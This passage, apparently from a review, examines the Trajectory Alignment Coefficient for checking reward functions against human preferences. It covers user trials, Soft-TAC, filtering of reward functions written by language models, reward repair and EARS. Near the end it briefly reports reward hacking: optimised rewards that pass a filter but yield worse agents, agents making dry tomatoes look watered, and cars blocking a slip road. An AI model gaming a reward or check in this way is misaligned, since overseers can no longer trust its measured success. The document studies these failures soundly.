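Training can also fail to find the behaviour that a correct reward function favours. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on 17 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, using three learning algorithms with 18 settings each. The two reward functions that produce exactly the true ordering, [0, 0, 10, 10] and [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], gave the best results, which suggests that a correct ordering helps. But agents trained on these two averaged only 50 and 52 meals per run at the end of training, with standard deviations of 34 and 37, so the results still depended heavily on the algorithm, its settings and chance.

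Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one cause for policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. These methods adjust a number for each possible output, and a higher number makes the output more likely. In the simplest case, the number for output y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of the output, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward the model currently earns. If all likely outputs have nearly the same reward, every rate is close to zero, so the model hardly learns, even if the tiny differences in reward all rank the outputs correctly.

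Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward function that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, and fast with another that ranks at most 2/n of the pairs correctly, where n is the number of outputs. Reward function B ranks 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, which is exactly 2/n for n = 100.

A strict crash penalty could have this effect. Suppose an algorithm rescales returns of 10 for a completed trip, 0 for a parked car and −5,000 for a crash so that they span 1 point. The completed trip then scores only 0.002 more than the parked car, which gives an agent that has learned not to crash very little signal for learning to drive.

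To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models, with a seventh serving as the true reward. They made one of the six by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs from the language model's own outputs.

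After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the rewards, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, and other sets of reward models could give a different result. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because gains from an inaccurate reward level off sooner and may reverse. A perfect ranking is sufficient if a program only generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

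Razin and colleagues also show that different starting models learn best from different rewards. The TAC doesn't depend on the agent, so it can't be used to predict which correct reward function a particular agent will learn best from.

Some ranking errors even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If a model initially produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, V is −0.62, and the formula gives a rate of 0.016 for the best output and 0.28 for the mediocre one. The model soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, and takes a very long time to move away from it.

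If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output becomes more likely during training. With 100 outputs, this faulty reward has a TAC of 0.71, because it ties the mediocre output with 98 worse ones. Yet the model learns faster from it than from the true reward, which has a TAC of 1.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, a model given half a point for each could end up learning only the easier one, while a model given a point only for following both could learn both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work.

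They also tried to make accuracy a better predictor by ignoring mistakes in ranking two outputs that both earn less than the model's current average, since training makes such outputs less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ma and colleagues' direct test of the TAC in Gran Turismo was similarly discouraging unless they had about 100 preferences.

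### Telling the causes apart

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward function that is correct and easy to learn from. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent trains in Hungry-Thirsty with the food always in the upper right corner. "Go to the food" and "go to the upper right corner" then produce the same runs and the same return, so nothing in training favours one over the other. If the food later moves, an agent that has learned the second rule still walks to the now-empty corner, even though the reward function ranks that run below one in which the agent eats.

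A designer can often tell these failures apart by calculating the return of the bad runs and asking people whether they agree with the ranking.

| Cause | Return the agent earns | Do people agree with the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | No, they prefer runs with lower returns |
| Correct reward that is hard to learn from | Low, even in training | Yes |
| Correct reward, wrong goal | High in training, low when conditions change | Yes |

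Only a wrong reward produces discordant pairs, so it is the only one of these faults that the TAC can detect. If a correct reward is hard to learn from, the designer can change the algorithm or add potential-based shaping. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, it needs more varied training, such as runs with the food in different corners. In either case, rewriting the reward function could spoil an ordering that was already right.

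## Trials with reinforcement-learning practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues ran two trials of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), each with 11 participants. The first tested TAC as a way to choose between finished reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, and the second, run later, tested it as a guide for writing a reward function in Lunar Lander.

### Choosing between finished reward functions

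All 11 participants in the Hungry-Thirsty trial had done research on reinforcement learning, nine had taken a graduate course in it, and three had used it at work. They read the rules of the task, took a short quiz and played the game. They then watched clips of 12 runs, ranked from best to worst. Participants were to treat the ranking as if it came from a domain expert, but Muslimani and colleagues had ranked the runs by number of meals.

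In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one they thought fitted the expert's preferences better. The trial had a within-subjects design, which means that every participant worked under every condition. There were three conditions, with four rounds in each:

- **Control:** the two reward functions alone.
- **Score:** the reward functions and the TAC of each.
- **Score and plot:** the same information, plus a plot with a line for each run that joins its place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's ranking. Two lines that cross show a discordant pair.

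Participants could go back to the ranking and the clips in all three conditions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function ate more meals than agents trained on the other one, both at the end of training and over the whole of training. The agents used three learning algorithms with many settings so that the result would not depend on one lucky combination.

| | Control | Score | Score and plot |
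|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Time taken | 11.0 min | 5.6 min | 6.6 min |

Muslimani and colleagues measured workload with a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. The differences from the control condition were statistically significant for accuracy and workload, but not for time after the researchers applied a stricter threshold to account for testing several differences.

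Muslimani and colleagues report in their abstract that the score raised the success rate by 41% and reduced workload by a factor of 1.5, and that 82% of users preferred it. The 41% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 28 percentage points. The workload ratio is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, not 0.

The 82% is the nine of 11 participants who voted for either of the two conditions with a score as giving the most useful information. A person voting at random among the three conditions would pick one with a score two-thirds of the time, so at least nine of 11 would do so 23% of the time. All 11 said one of the conditions with a score made choosing easiest, which is stronger evidence because random voting would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

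Participants varied widely around these averages. Without the score, six did no better than guessing and three made no mistakes. Someone guessing would get all four rounds right one time in 16, so luck could explain one of the three perfect results but probably not all of them. Six of the 11, including some who did no better than guessing, spent more time without the score than with it and still chose worse, so the extra time did not make up for the missing information.

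### How hard the choices were

Most of the choices were between a usable reward function and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward function averaged between 30 and 52 meals per run, while agents trained on the other averaged fewer than two. In the remaining pair, the averages were 39 and 31. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the score helps people choose between two reasonable candidates.

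In all 12 pairs, the better reward function gives a lower reward than the other for being hungry but not thirsty. All the useless ones give a positive reward for that state, which an agent can collect by staying at the water and never eating. A participant who noticed this pattern could have answered every round correctly without a score, and perhaps the three with perfect results did.

Two of the useless reward functions appear in four pairs each. A participant who saw a low score for one of them might have recognised it in a later round that showed no score. This would have improved the control results, so the trial may understate the benefit of the score.

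The score was unusually accurate, however, because the number of meals determined both the expert's ranking and which choices counted as correct. A real expert makes mistakes and may care about things that nobody measures afterwards. The trial shows that practitioners can make good use of a score based on a perfect ranking, but not how much they would gain from an imperfect one.

The procedure was also slightly inconsistent. Two participants used an earlier version of the study, which had slightly different instructions and reward functions and did not let them play the game.

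### A bare score or a plot

Eight of the 11 participants liked the score and plot together best. One wrote that the combination "let me see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Seven liked the control condition least, including one who found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Another said the trajectories contained all the information needed to decide, but working through them on paper would be slow and difficult. Two participants liked the score alone least, because a single number left out too much detail.

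The plot made little difference to the results, since an accuracy of 95% instead of 93% amounts to about one more correct choice among all the participants. This is unsurprising because someone choosing between two finished reward functions only has to see which has the higher score. The three participants who made no mistakes in the control condition took longer with the plot than without any help. A plot should be more useful to someone who has to repair a reward function, because it shows which runs are in the wrong place.

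People's preference for a tool is also weak evidence that it improves their work. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to describe a desired behaviour to a machine, either by stating a goal or by writing a reward function. Participants strongly preferred goals but were about as good at specifying and interpreting reward functions as they were with goals.

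### Tuning a lunar lander

In the Lunar Lander trial, participants set the weights of a reward function that sums eight weighted features. Four are changes in the craft's distance from the pad, its speed, its tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. The other four are use of the side engine, use of the main engine, a crash and a safe landing. Muslimani and colleagues chose this task partly because its built-in weights differ greatly in size, so equal weights do not work well. All 11 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work.

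This time a researcher supplied the preferences, judging 148 pairs of clips from the videos alone, without seeing rewards or other measurements. If both craft landed on the pad, the researcher preferred the more efficient landing. If both failed, the researcher might prefer a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, chosen at random, to learn what the researcher wanted.

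Muslimani and colleagues used a between-subjects design, randomly assigning five people to a control group and six to a group that saw the TAC. In both groups, participants who changed a weight immediately saw the new returns of the two clips in each pair. The control participants could therefore check whether the preferred clip had the higher return, but they had to count the agreements themselves. Checking all 15 pairs after each of 50 changes would have taken 750 comparisons.

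Participants could not train agents during the session because training takes too long. Muslimani and colleagues trained the agents afterwards, with five training runs and 125 test flights for each participant's final reward function. A flight counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

Agents succeeded on 63% of flights with the TAC group's reward functions and on 20% with the control group's. Average workload was 2.81 with the TAC and 4.07 without it, a reduction of about 30%. The table lists the participants by the TAC of their final reward function.

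| Final TAC | Group | Flights that landed on the pad | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | TAC | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | TAC | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | TAC | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | TAC | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | Control | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | Control | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | TAC | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | Control | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | TAC | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | Control | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | Control | 0% | 79 |

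The control group's 20% comes entirely from one participant. The TAC didn't save much effort, either. Participants averaged 44 changes with it and 50 without it, a small difference given that individuals made anywhere from 5 to 89.

### High scores and failed landings

The three reward functions with the lowest scores contain obvious faults. Two give a positive weight to the change in distance to the pad, which rewards the craft for moving away from it. Their designers probably got the sign wrong. The third gives the craft 20 points for crashing.

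One of the two participants who rewarded moving away could see the TAC but stopped at 0.42, which means agreement on about 71% of pairs. That may have seemed good enough to someone who didn't know that another participant would reach 0.81. Designers can act on a score more easily if they have some idea of how high it could go.

Higher up the table, the score predicts agents' performance less reliably. The participants with scores of 0.68 and 0.62 chose the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely. But agents trained on the first reward function never landed on the pad, while those trained on the second always did. One of the few differences is that the first subtracts 0.1 points for each step with an engine on. An agent that fires one engine for 100 steps loses 10 points, as much as for a crash, so agents may have learned to crash early. The expert's preference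 for quick crashes over long hovers may also have raised this reward function's score.

The reward function with a score of 0.73 gives 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It gives an agent no guidance on the way down and no reason to choose the pad over the ground beside it, which may explain why only 17% of flights succeeded.

Still, the score was informative overall. Among the 11 reward functions, 43 pairs had different landing rates, and in 34 of these (79%) the function with the higher TAC had the higher landing rate.

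### How firm the results are

Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 for the difference in landing rates, just below the usual limit of 0.05. They used a one-sided test, which considers only differences in favour of the TAC. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.045, because in 21 of the 462 ways to divide the 11 results into groups of six and five, the group of six ranks at least as high as the TAC group did. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, doubles this to 0.09, above the limit.

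A misleading score could make a designer's work worse, which makes a one-sided test harder to justify. The result also depends heavily on individual participants. If the agents that landed on the pad in 17% of flights had never done so, even the one-sided p-value would have been 11%.

The reduction in workload is better supported, with a one-sided p-value of 0.018 (about 0.036 two-sided). However, the questionnaire also asks people how successful they think they were. The TAC gave participants a running measure of their success, so part of the reduction may reflect reassurance rather than easier work.

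With so few people, random assignment can also produce unequal groups. On average, participants rated their experience of reward design at 5.8 out of 7 in the TAC group and 5.0 in the control group. Muslimani and colleagues found no significant difference, but they tested whether the TAC group had less experience (p = 0.79). Testing whether it had more would give p = 0.21, which is still not significant, though a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

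The controls already saw the returns, so the design suggests that any benefit came from summarising them in one number. But the TAC may also have contained extra information. Without ties, a score based on 15 pairs can be 0.60, 0.73 or 0.87, but nothing in between. Most of the final scores in the table don't match the values possible with 15 pairs, although they are possible with all 148. If participants saw scores based on all 148 pairs while they worked, the TAC group benefited from 133 judgements that the controls never saw.

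### Comparisons still to make

Neither trial compared the TAC with trial and error, which Booth and colleagues found most practitioners use. That method usually involves training agents and watching them, which the control groups could not do. The trials therefore suggest that a score is more helpful than studying a formula or a list of returns, but they don't show whether a designer would do better to spend the same time training agents.

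The results also leave out the time the expert spends making judgements, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge for the Hungry-Thirsty trial. The score saved participants in that trial an average of 82 seconds per choice. Ranking 12 runs takes up to 33 comparisons, or 11 minutes at 20 seconds each, so a designer would have to make about eight choices to recover that time. The ranking is more worthwhile if the designer can reuse it for many candidates, or if a better choice avoids a long training run on a bad reward function. The controls in both trials also had the expert's preferences to study, so the results don't show how much a designer without any would gain by collecting them.

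No other research group appears to have repeated either trial. A related study, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), looked at how to collect judgements more efficiently. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning gave feedback on simulated robots. They spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in pairs and another 21 minutes using an interface that let them compare whole groups. The order varied between participants.

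The group interface led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions. If each interface were equally likely to win a session, the group interface would win at least seven 17% of the time, and the study does not present the result as statistically significant. If a larger trial confirmed the advantage, the group interface might help experts provide more useful judgements in the same time, although this study used the judgements to train a reward model, not to calculate a TAC.

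## Using the score to learn, select and repair rewards

Participants in the Lunar Lander trial changed their weights 44 times on average, even when they could see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that automatically finds weights that raise the score. Other systems use agreement with preferences to choose which machine-written rewards to train with, or to correct a reward function that has already failed.

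### Making the score trainable

Programs usually learn weights by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect a loss, a number that is higher when the weights are worse, then move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent doesn't work with the TAC because the TAC changes only in jumps.

Soft-TAC replaces these jumps with a smooth curve. For each pair, let d be the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other. Without ties, the TAC is the average of +1 for every positive d and −1 for every negative d. Soft-TAC is the average of

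tanh(αd)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when d is 0. As α grows, the curve gets steeper and approaches a step, and Soft-TAC approaches the TAC. The loss is 1 minus the average.

The table shows both scores for the four items in the driving example (completed trip, parked car, risky drive and crash), with α = 1.

| Crash return | TAC | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
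| −50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| −89 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| −100 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Most methods that learn rewards from preferences use a different loss, cross-entropy. It comes from the model in which people make more mistakes when two returns are close, and for one pair it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The two losses differ most on pairs where the reward function strongly favors the wrong trajectory. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the program to raise d.

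| d | Push from Soft-TAC (α = 1) | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |

At d = −5, the cross-entropy gradient is close to its maximum size, while the Soft-TAC gradient is close to zero. The small gradient helps if the person gave the wrong answer, because training barely fits that answer, but it hurts if the answer was right. If the initial weights score a crash 50 points above a parked car, that pair does almost nothing to correct them under Soft-TAC.

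Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five items, with feature values from 0 to 4, and a single weight to learn. Four comparisons correctly prefer the higher value, and a fifth wrongly prefers 2 to 4. Under cross-entropy, the wrong comparison pushes the weight down with a gradient of about 1.5, and each correct comparison pushes it up with a gradient of 0.3 to 0.4. These gradients balance at a weight of about 0.53. Under Soft-TAC, the gradient from the wrong comparison fades, and the weight reached 2.3 by the end of training.

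However, any positive weight ranks the five items correctly. The losses differ only in the size of the weight they produce, which would matter if the reward function had other parts with fixed weights. Under Soft-TAC, the weight has no limit in this example because a larger weight always lowers the loss a little, so its final size depends on when training stops.

### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem assumes that the preferences contain no mistakes, that at least one available reward function matches all of them, and that α grows without limit. Under these conditions, a reward function minimises the Soft-TAC loss if and only if it matches every preference in the data.

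The second theorem is the result about mistaken answers described earlier, and it also requires α to grow without limit. Its proof uses the fact that a pair's losses under the two possible answers always add up to 2. If the person is wrong with probability e, and the loss under the correct answer is L, the expected loss is

(1 − e)L + e(2 − L) = 2e + (1 − 2e)L

As long as e is below 1/2, mistakes shrink the differences between reward functions on this pair but don't reverse them. The theorem also assumes that some reward function has zero loss on every pair, because mistakes may shrink the differences on some pairs more than on others. The cross-entropy losses don't have a constant sum, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

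Muslimani and colleagues used α = 1 in all their experiments, so neither theorem strictly applies to those results. In the limit the theorems describe, the curve becomes a step again, so gradient descent has no usable gradient.

With α = 1, Soft-TAC also depends on the size of each difference. A reward function that ranks three pairs correctly, each by 0.1 points, has a Soft-TAC of 0.10. One that ranks two pairs correctly and one wrongly, all by wide margins, has a Soft-TAC of 0.33. Multiplying the first function by 30 would raise its score to 0.995, but a program can do this only if the weights are unlimited, and Muslimani and colleagues capped them. The assumption of a perfect match may have failed too, since none of their learned linear reward functions matched all the preferences.

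### Landings, robots and lap times

They compared the two losses on four tasks. The p-values in the table are for Soft-TAC against cross-entropy.

| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Built-in reward | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of flights landing on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
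| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 | 0.003 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo is statistically significant. In Lunar Lander, the program learned weights for the eight features used in the trial with practitioners, from the same 148 preferences. Its rewards did significantly better than those of participants who worked without the TAC (0.20), but not significantly better than those of participants who had it (0.63).

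For each loss, Muslimani and colleagues learned ten reward functions and trained one agent on each. With cross-entropy, the agents' success rates averaged 0.5 with a standard error of 0.17, the largest possible for ten values between 0 and 1 with that average. So five of the agents almost always landed on the pad and the other five almost never did. All ten reward functions had a TAC between 0.80 and 0.85, so the score did not predict this split, though luck in training may explain part of it.

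The built-in reward led to a landing on every flight although its TAC was 0.62, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the Soft-TAC rewards. Some of the preferences concern efficiency or failed flights, so matching them can raise the score without helping an agent land.

In Reacher and Hopper, the program learned a neural-network reward from each person's ratings. Soft-TAC gave better results for six of the seven people in Reacher, but one person accounted for over 60% of the total difference. In Hopper, Soft-TAC did better for three of six people. The rewards learned with either loss fell far short of the built-in rewards.

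For Gran Turismo, Muslimani and colleagues ranked laps by the game's own drivers from fastest to slowest, which gave 1,429 preferences without any human judgement. They learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed. With cross-entropy, the weight settled at about 0.5, half the built-in value, because a few misranked pairs cancelled the effect of the others, as in the five-item example. Soft-TAC produced weights from 3.9 to 8.2. Its agents were seven seconds faster per lap, averaged over 552 cars, and were also faster on a second track (135.9 seconds against 137.4).

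Soft-TAC clearly succeeds here, although a designer could also find a good value for one weight by trying a few. The TAC barely reflects the improvement, at 0.97 for the Soft-TAC rewards and 0.965 for the others, a difference of about four pairs out of 1,429.

Muslimani and colleagues also tried to teach driving styles. Experts ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 preferences. For each style, the program learned two weights, a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions. The aggressive reward had an overtaking weight of about 2.8 and almost no collision penalty, while the timid one had no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.2 or more.

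| Average per race | Aggressive reward | Timid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Times off the track | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Part of this contrast comes from selection, because Muslimani and colleagues picked the training snapshots that showed each style most strongly. The same procedure gave 9.3 and 4.4 collisions with the built-in reward, so selection can't explain most of the gap. The only significant difference from cross-entropy was that aggressive agents left the track more often.

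The timid rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, so they agreed with only 36% of the preferences they were trained on. Muslimani and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that the program couldn't choose negative weights. Ranking timid races first may require a penalty for overtaking, since the fixed reward for progress probably favours bold drivers, and the overtaking weight ended at exactly 0 every time. The agents still drove timidly, so a bad score doesn't always mean bad behaviour.

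### Filtering machine-written rewards

A language model can write reward functions much faster than anyone can train agents on them. In the Gran Turismo system built by Ma and colleagues, a model writes ten reward functions per round, and the system trains agents on the five with the highest TAC. A full training run takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Runs within a round are a fifth as long, about two days each, so skipping the other five saves about ten days of machine time.

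The filter had too few preferences to be reliable, and none in the first round, but the full system worked well. In all ten attempts, the final agent stayed within the limits for collisions and time off the course, and in three it finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with an expert-designed reward. A simpler version that wrote and trained one reward function per round stayed within the limits in eight attempts and finished higher than GT Sophy in one. But the full system trained five times as many agents, and Ma and colleagues did not test a version that picked five candidates at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether the filter helped.

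They also calculated the TAC from average reward per step instead of return, because their clips differed in length. This makes sense for a long race, but it would hide faults in tasks where the length of a run matters. On the board with the door, every run averages −1 per move, so all runs would tie.

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, describe a filter that needs only one expert trajectory and a set of recorded trajectories without rewards. A language model writes five reward functions, and a program gives each a dominance score:

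S = ½ × (share of recorded trajectories that do not outrank the expert + share of noisy copies that do not)

The noisy copies are 10,000 versions of the expert trajectory with small random errors in the observations and actions. A trajectory outranks the expert only if its return is more than 1% higher. If there were no tolerance and no ties, 2S − 1 would be the average TAC over the two sets of comparisons.

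Unlike the usual TAC, the dominance score depends only on whether the expert is at the top. In the earlier example of 100 trajectories, with the best one as the expert, reward function B (best trajectory first, the rest reversed) gets a share of 1 on the recorded trajectories. Reward function A (worst trajectory first, the rest correct) gets 98/99. Ranking B higher is right for an agent that searches thoroughly, but A loses only about 1% for a disastrous mistake.

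The 1% tolerance also allows a useless reward function to get a perfect dominance score. If a reward function gives the same positive reward at every step and all runs are equally long, every run has the same return as the expert, so none exceeds it by 1%. A language model is unlikely to write such a function by chance, but a program that optimises the score could produce one.

To improve the rewards, the language model compares the functions with the highest and lowest scores and writes five revised versions. Sun and colleagues then use the best function to label the recorded data and train an agent on it. These agents scored a total of 725 on nine walking and running datasets, compared with 692 for agents trained on the true reward and 713 for the best competing method. On six maze datasets, the totals were 409, 378 and 401, respectively.

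The agents performed best after one round of revision for walking and running and after two for the mazes, then got worse with further rounds. The program keeps the highest-scoring function from all rounds, so the later rewards had dominance scores at least as high as the earlier ones, even though they produced worse agents. Sun and colleagues suspect that reward hacking was partly to blame.

### Repairing a flawed reward

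A designer whose reward function has failed doesn't have to start again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the original and learn a correction g for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
2. Pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
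3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

Suppose the original reward gives 20 points to a run in which self-driving cars block the slip road and 15 to an ordinary run, but people prefer the ordinary one. Either adding 6 points to the ordinary run or taking 6 from the blocking run would correct the order. However, the ordinary run comes from an imperfect policy, so adding points would also reward its mistakes.

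Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. One discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other discourages corrections to the preferred run in pairs that the original reward ranks incorrectly, so the program mostly lowers the return of the rejected run. Both penalties weaken over time, in case the original reward has faults that require a different correction.

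They tested the method on tasks with pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, and on a gridworld where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. Within the available number of preferences, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the two penalties. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. Its agents also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

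When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the penalties but still compared each new agent with the reference policy, the results were worse and less stable, because the corrected reward function rewarded agents for copying the reference policy's mistakes.

The preferences came from the true reward with random errors added, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people's preferences. In the insulin task, an agent trained on the repaired reward eventually gave worse treatment when training ran longer than it had during the repair. This suggests that a repair may correct the reward only for behaviour that agents reached during the repair.

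### Preferences over imagined trajectories

Repairing a reward requires repeated training, which can be too slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* proposes Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that needs no real trajectories.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features, such as the share of people who are critically ill, and a plausible range for each feature's total over a run. In the second stage, a program creates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It collects preferences on pairs of trajectories that differ in at most two features, choosing the pairs that the remaining possible reward functions rank most differently. It then finds weights that fit these preferences.

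This resembles the method by Shi and Knox, except that language models choose the features and can also answer the questions. In the main test where a language model answered them, it labelled the pairs after reading a description of the goals like one a careful person might write. The table compares EARS with asking a language model to write a reward function from the same description. The scores are TAC against the true reward for five of the six targets.

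| Target reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, putting health first | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, putting cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pandemic, ignoring political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |

For the first insulin reward, EARS raised agreement from about 64% to 93% of pairs. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard error for direct prompting is 0.29, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

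EARS failed completely on the traffic reward that combines speed with safe distances. It scored only 0.20 even when the description came straight from the true reward's code. It scored 0.32 with a similarly detailed description of a pandemic reward that penalises tightening the rules when infections are low.

Some of the targets are the flawed rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to repair, which ignore political cost, put the cost of insulin first or reward average speed alone. EARS recovered these fairly well, perhaps because they are simpler than the rewards that express the full intention. Its 0.95 for average speed therefore means it agreed closely with a reward that leads trained cars to block the slip road.

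The paper reports only agreement and does not train an agent on any of the learned rewards. It explains that training takes a lot of compute in these tasks and finding the best policy is infeasible. The omission is important in the insulin task, where the true reward subtracts ten trillion points if the patient dies. A TAC of 0.85 means that about seven pairs in 100 are in the wrong order, but it doesn't show whether any of those pairs rank a run in which the patient dies above one in which the patient lives.

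### When the target is also the test

If a program chooses a reward function because it has a high TAC, that TAC is no longer independent evidence that the reward function is good. With few comparisons, it may not be evidence at all. Suppose someone answers 15 comparisons by tossing a coin. A program with eight adjustable weights could match all 15 answers about 60% of the time, by a standard counting argument that assumes no coincidences among the feature totals. The TAC would then be 1, even though the answers contain no information.

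A perfect match by chance is practically impossible with 148 comparisons, but a score calculated on the training data is still likely to be too high. Muslimani and colleagues do not mention keeping any comparisons out of training, and they used the TAC to decide when to stop. The Lunar Lander scores of 0.81 to 0.88 are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.62 of the built-in reward, which was not fitted to those preferences.

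Test data can also enter training indirectly. In another experiment, EARS learned from simulated preferences instead of a language model's. To judge imagined trajectories, the simulated person needed a version of the true reward that worked on feature totals. The researchers fitted this version to the same 500 trajectories they later used to calculate the TAC, so the scores, such as 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards, may be too high. The results in the table above don't have this problem.

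The usual remedy is to test the reward function on data the program has never used. The tester should set aside whole trajectories, not just pairs. If the program learns that A is better than B and B is better than C, a test on A and C adds little. In the lap-time experiment, 56 laps gave 1,429 of the 1,540 possible pairs, so the training pairs would have implied the answers to most of the others. Setting aside 11 laps would leave 990 possible pairs for training and 55 for testing, with no lap in both sets.

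A test on 55 pairs gives only a rough score. If a reward function agrees with 90% of preferences, its TAC has a standard error of about 0.08 when the pairs are independent, and more when they share trajectories. The test could detect severe overfitting but could not reliably distinguish a score of 0.965 from one of 0.97.

Choosing the best of many candidates on a test set also makes the winner's score too high on average. Suppose ten reward functions all have a true TAC of 0.5, and a tester scores each on 30 pairs. If the errors in the scores are independent, the highest score will average about 0.74 by luck alone. The designer needs another set of trajectories to measure how good the winner is.

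Trajectories set aside from the original collection still can't show behaviour that appears only after training on the new reward. To see that behaviour, the designer needs fresh runs from the new agent, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues already collect in every round of repair. The designer could test the current reward function without collecting more data by scoring it on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data. If the score is high on the old pairs and low on the new ones, the agent has probably found behaviour that the reward function overrates.
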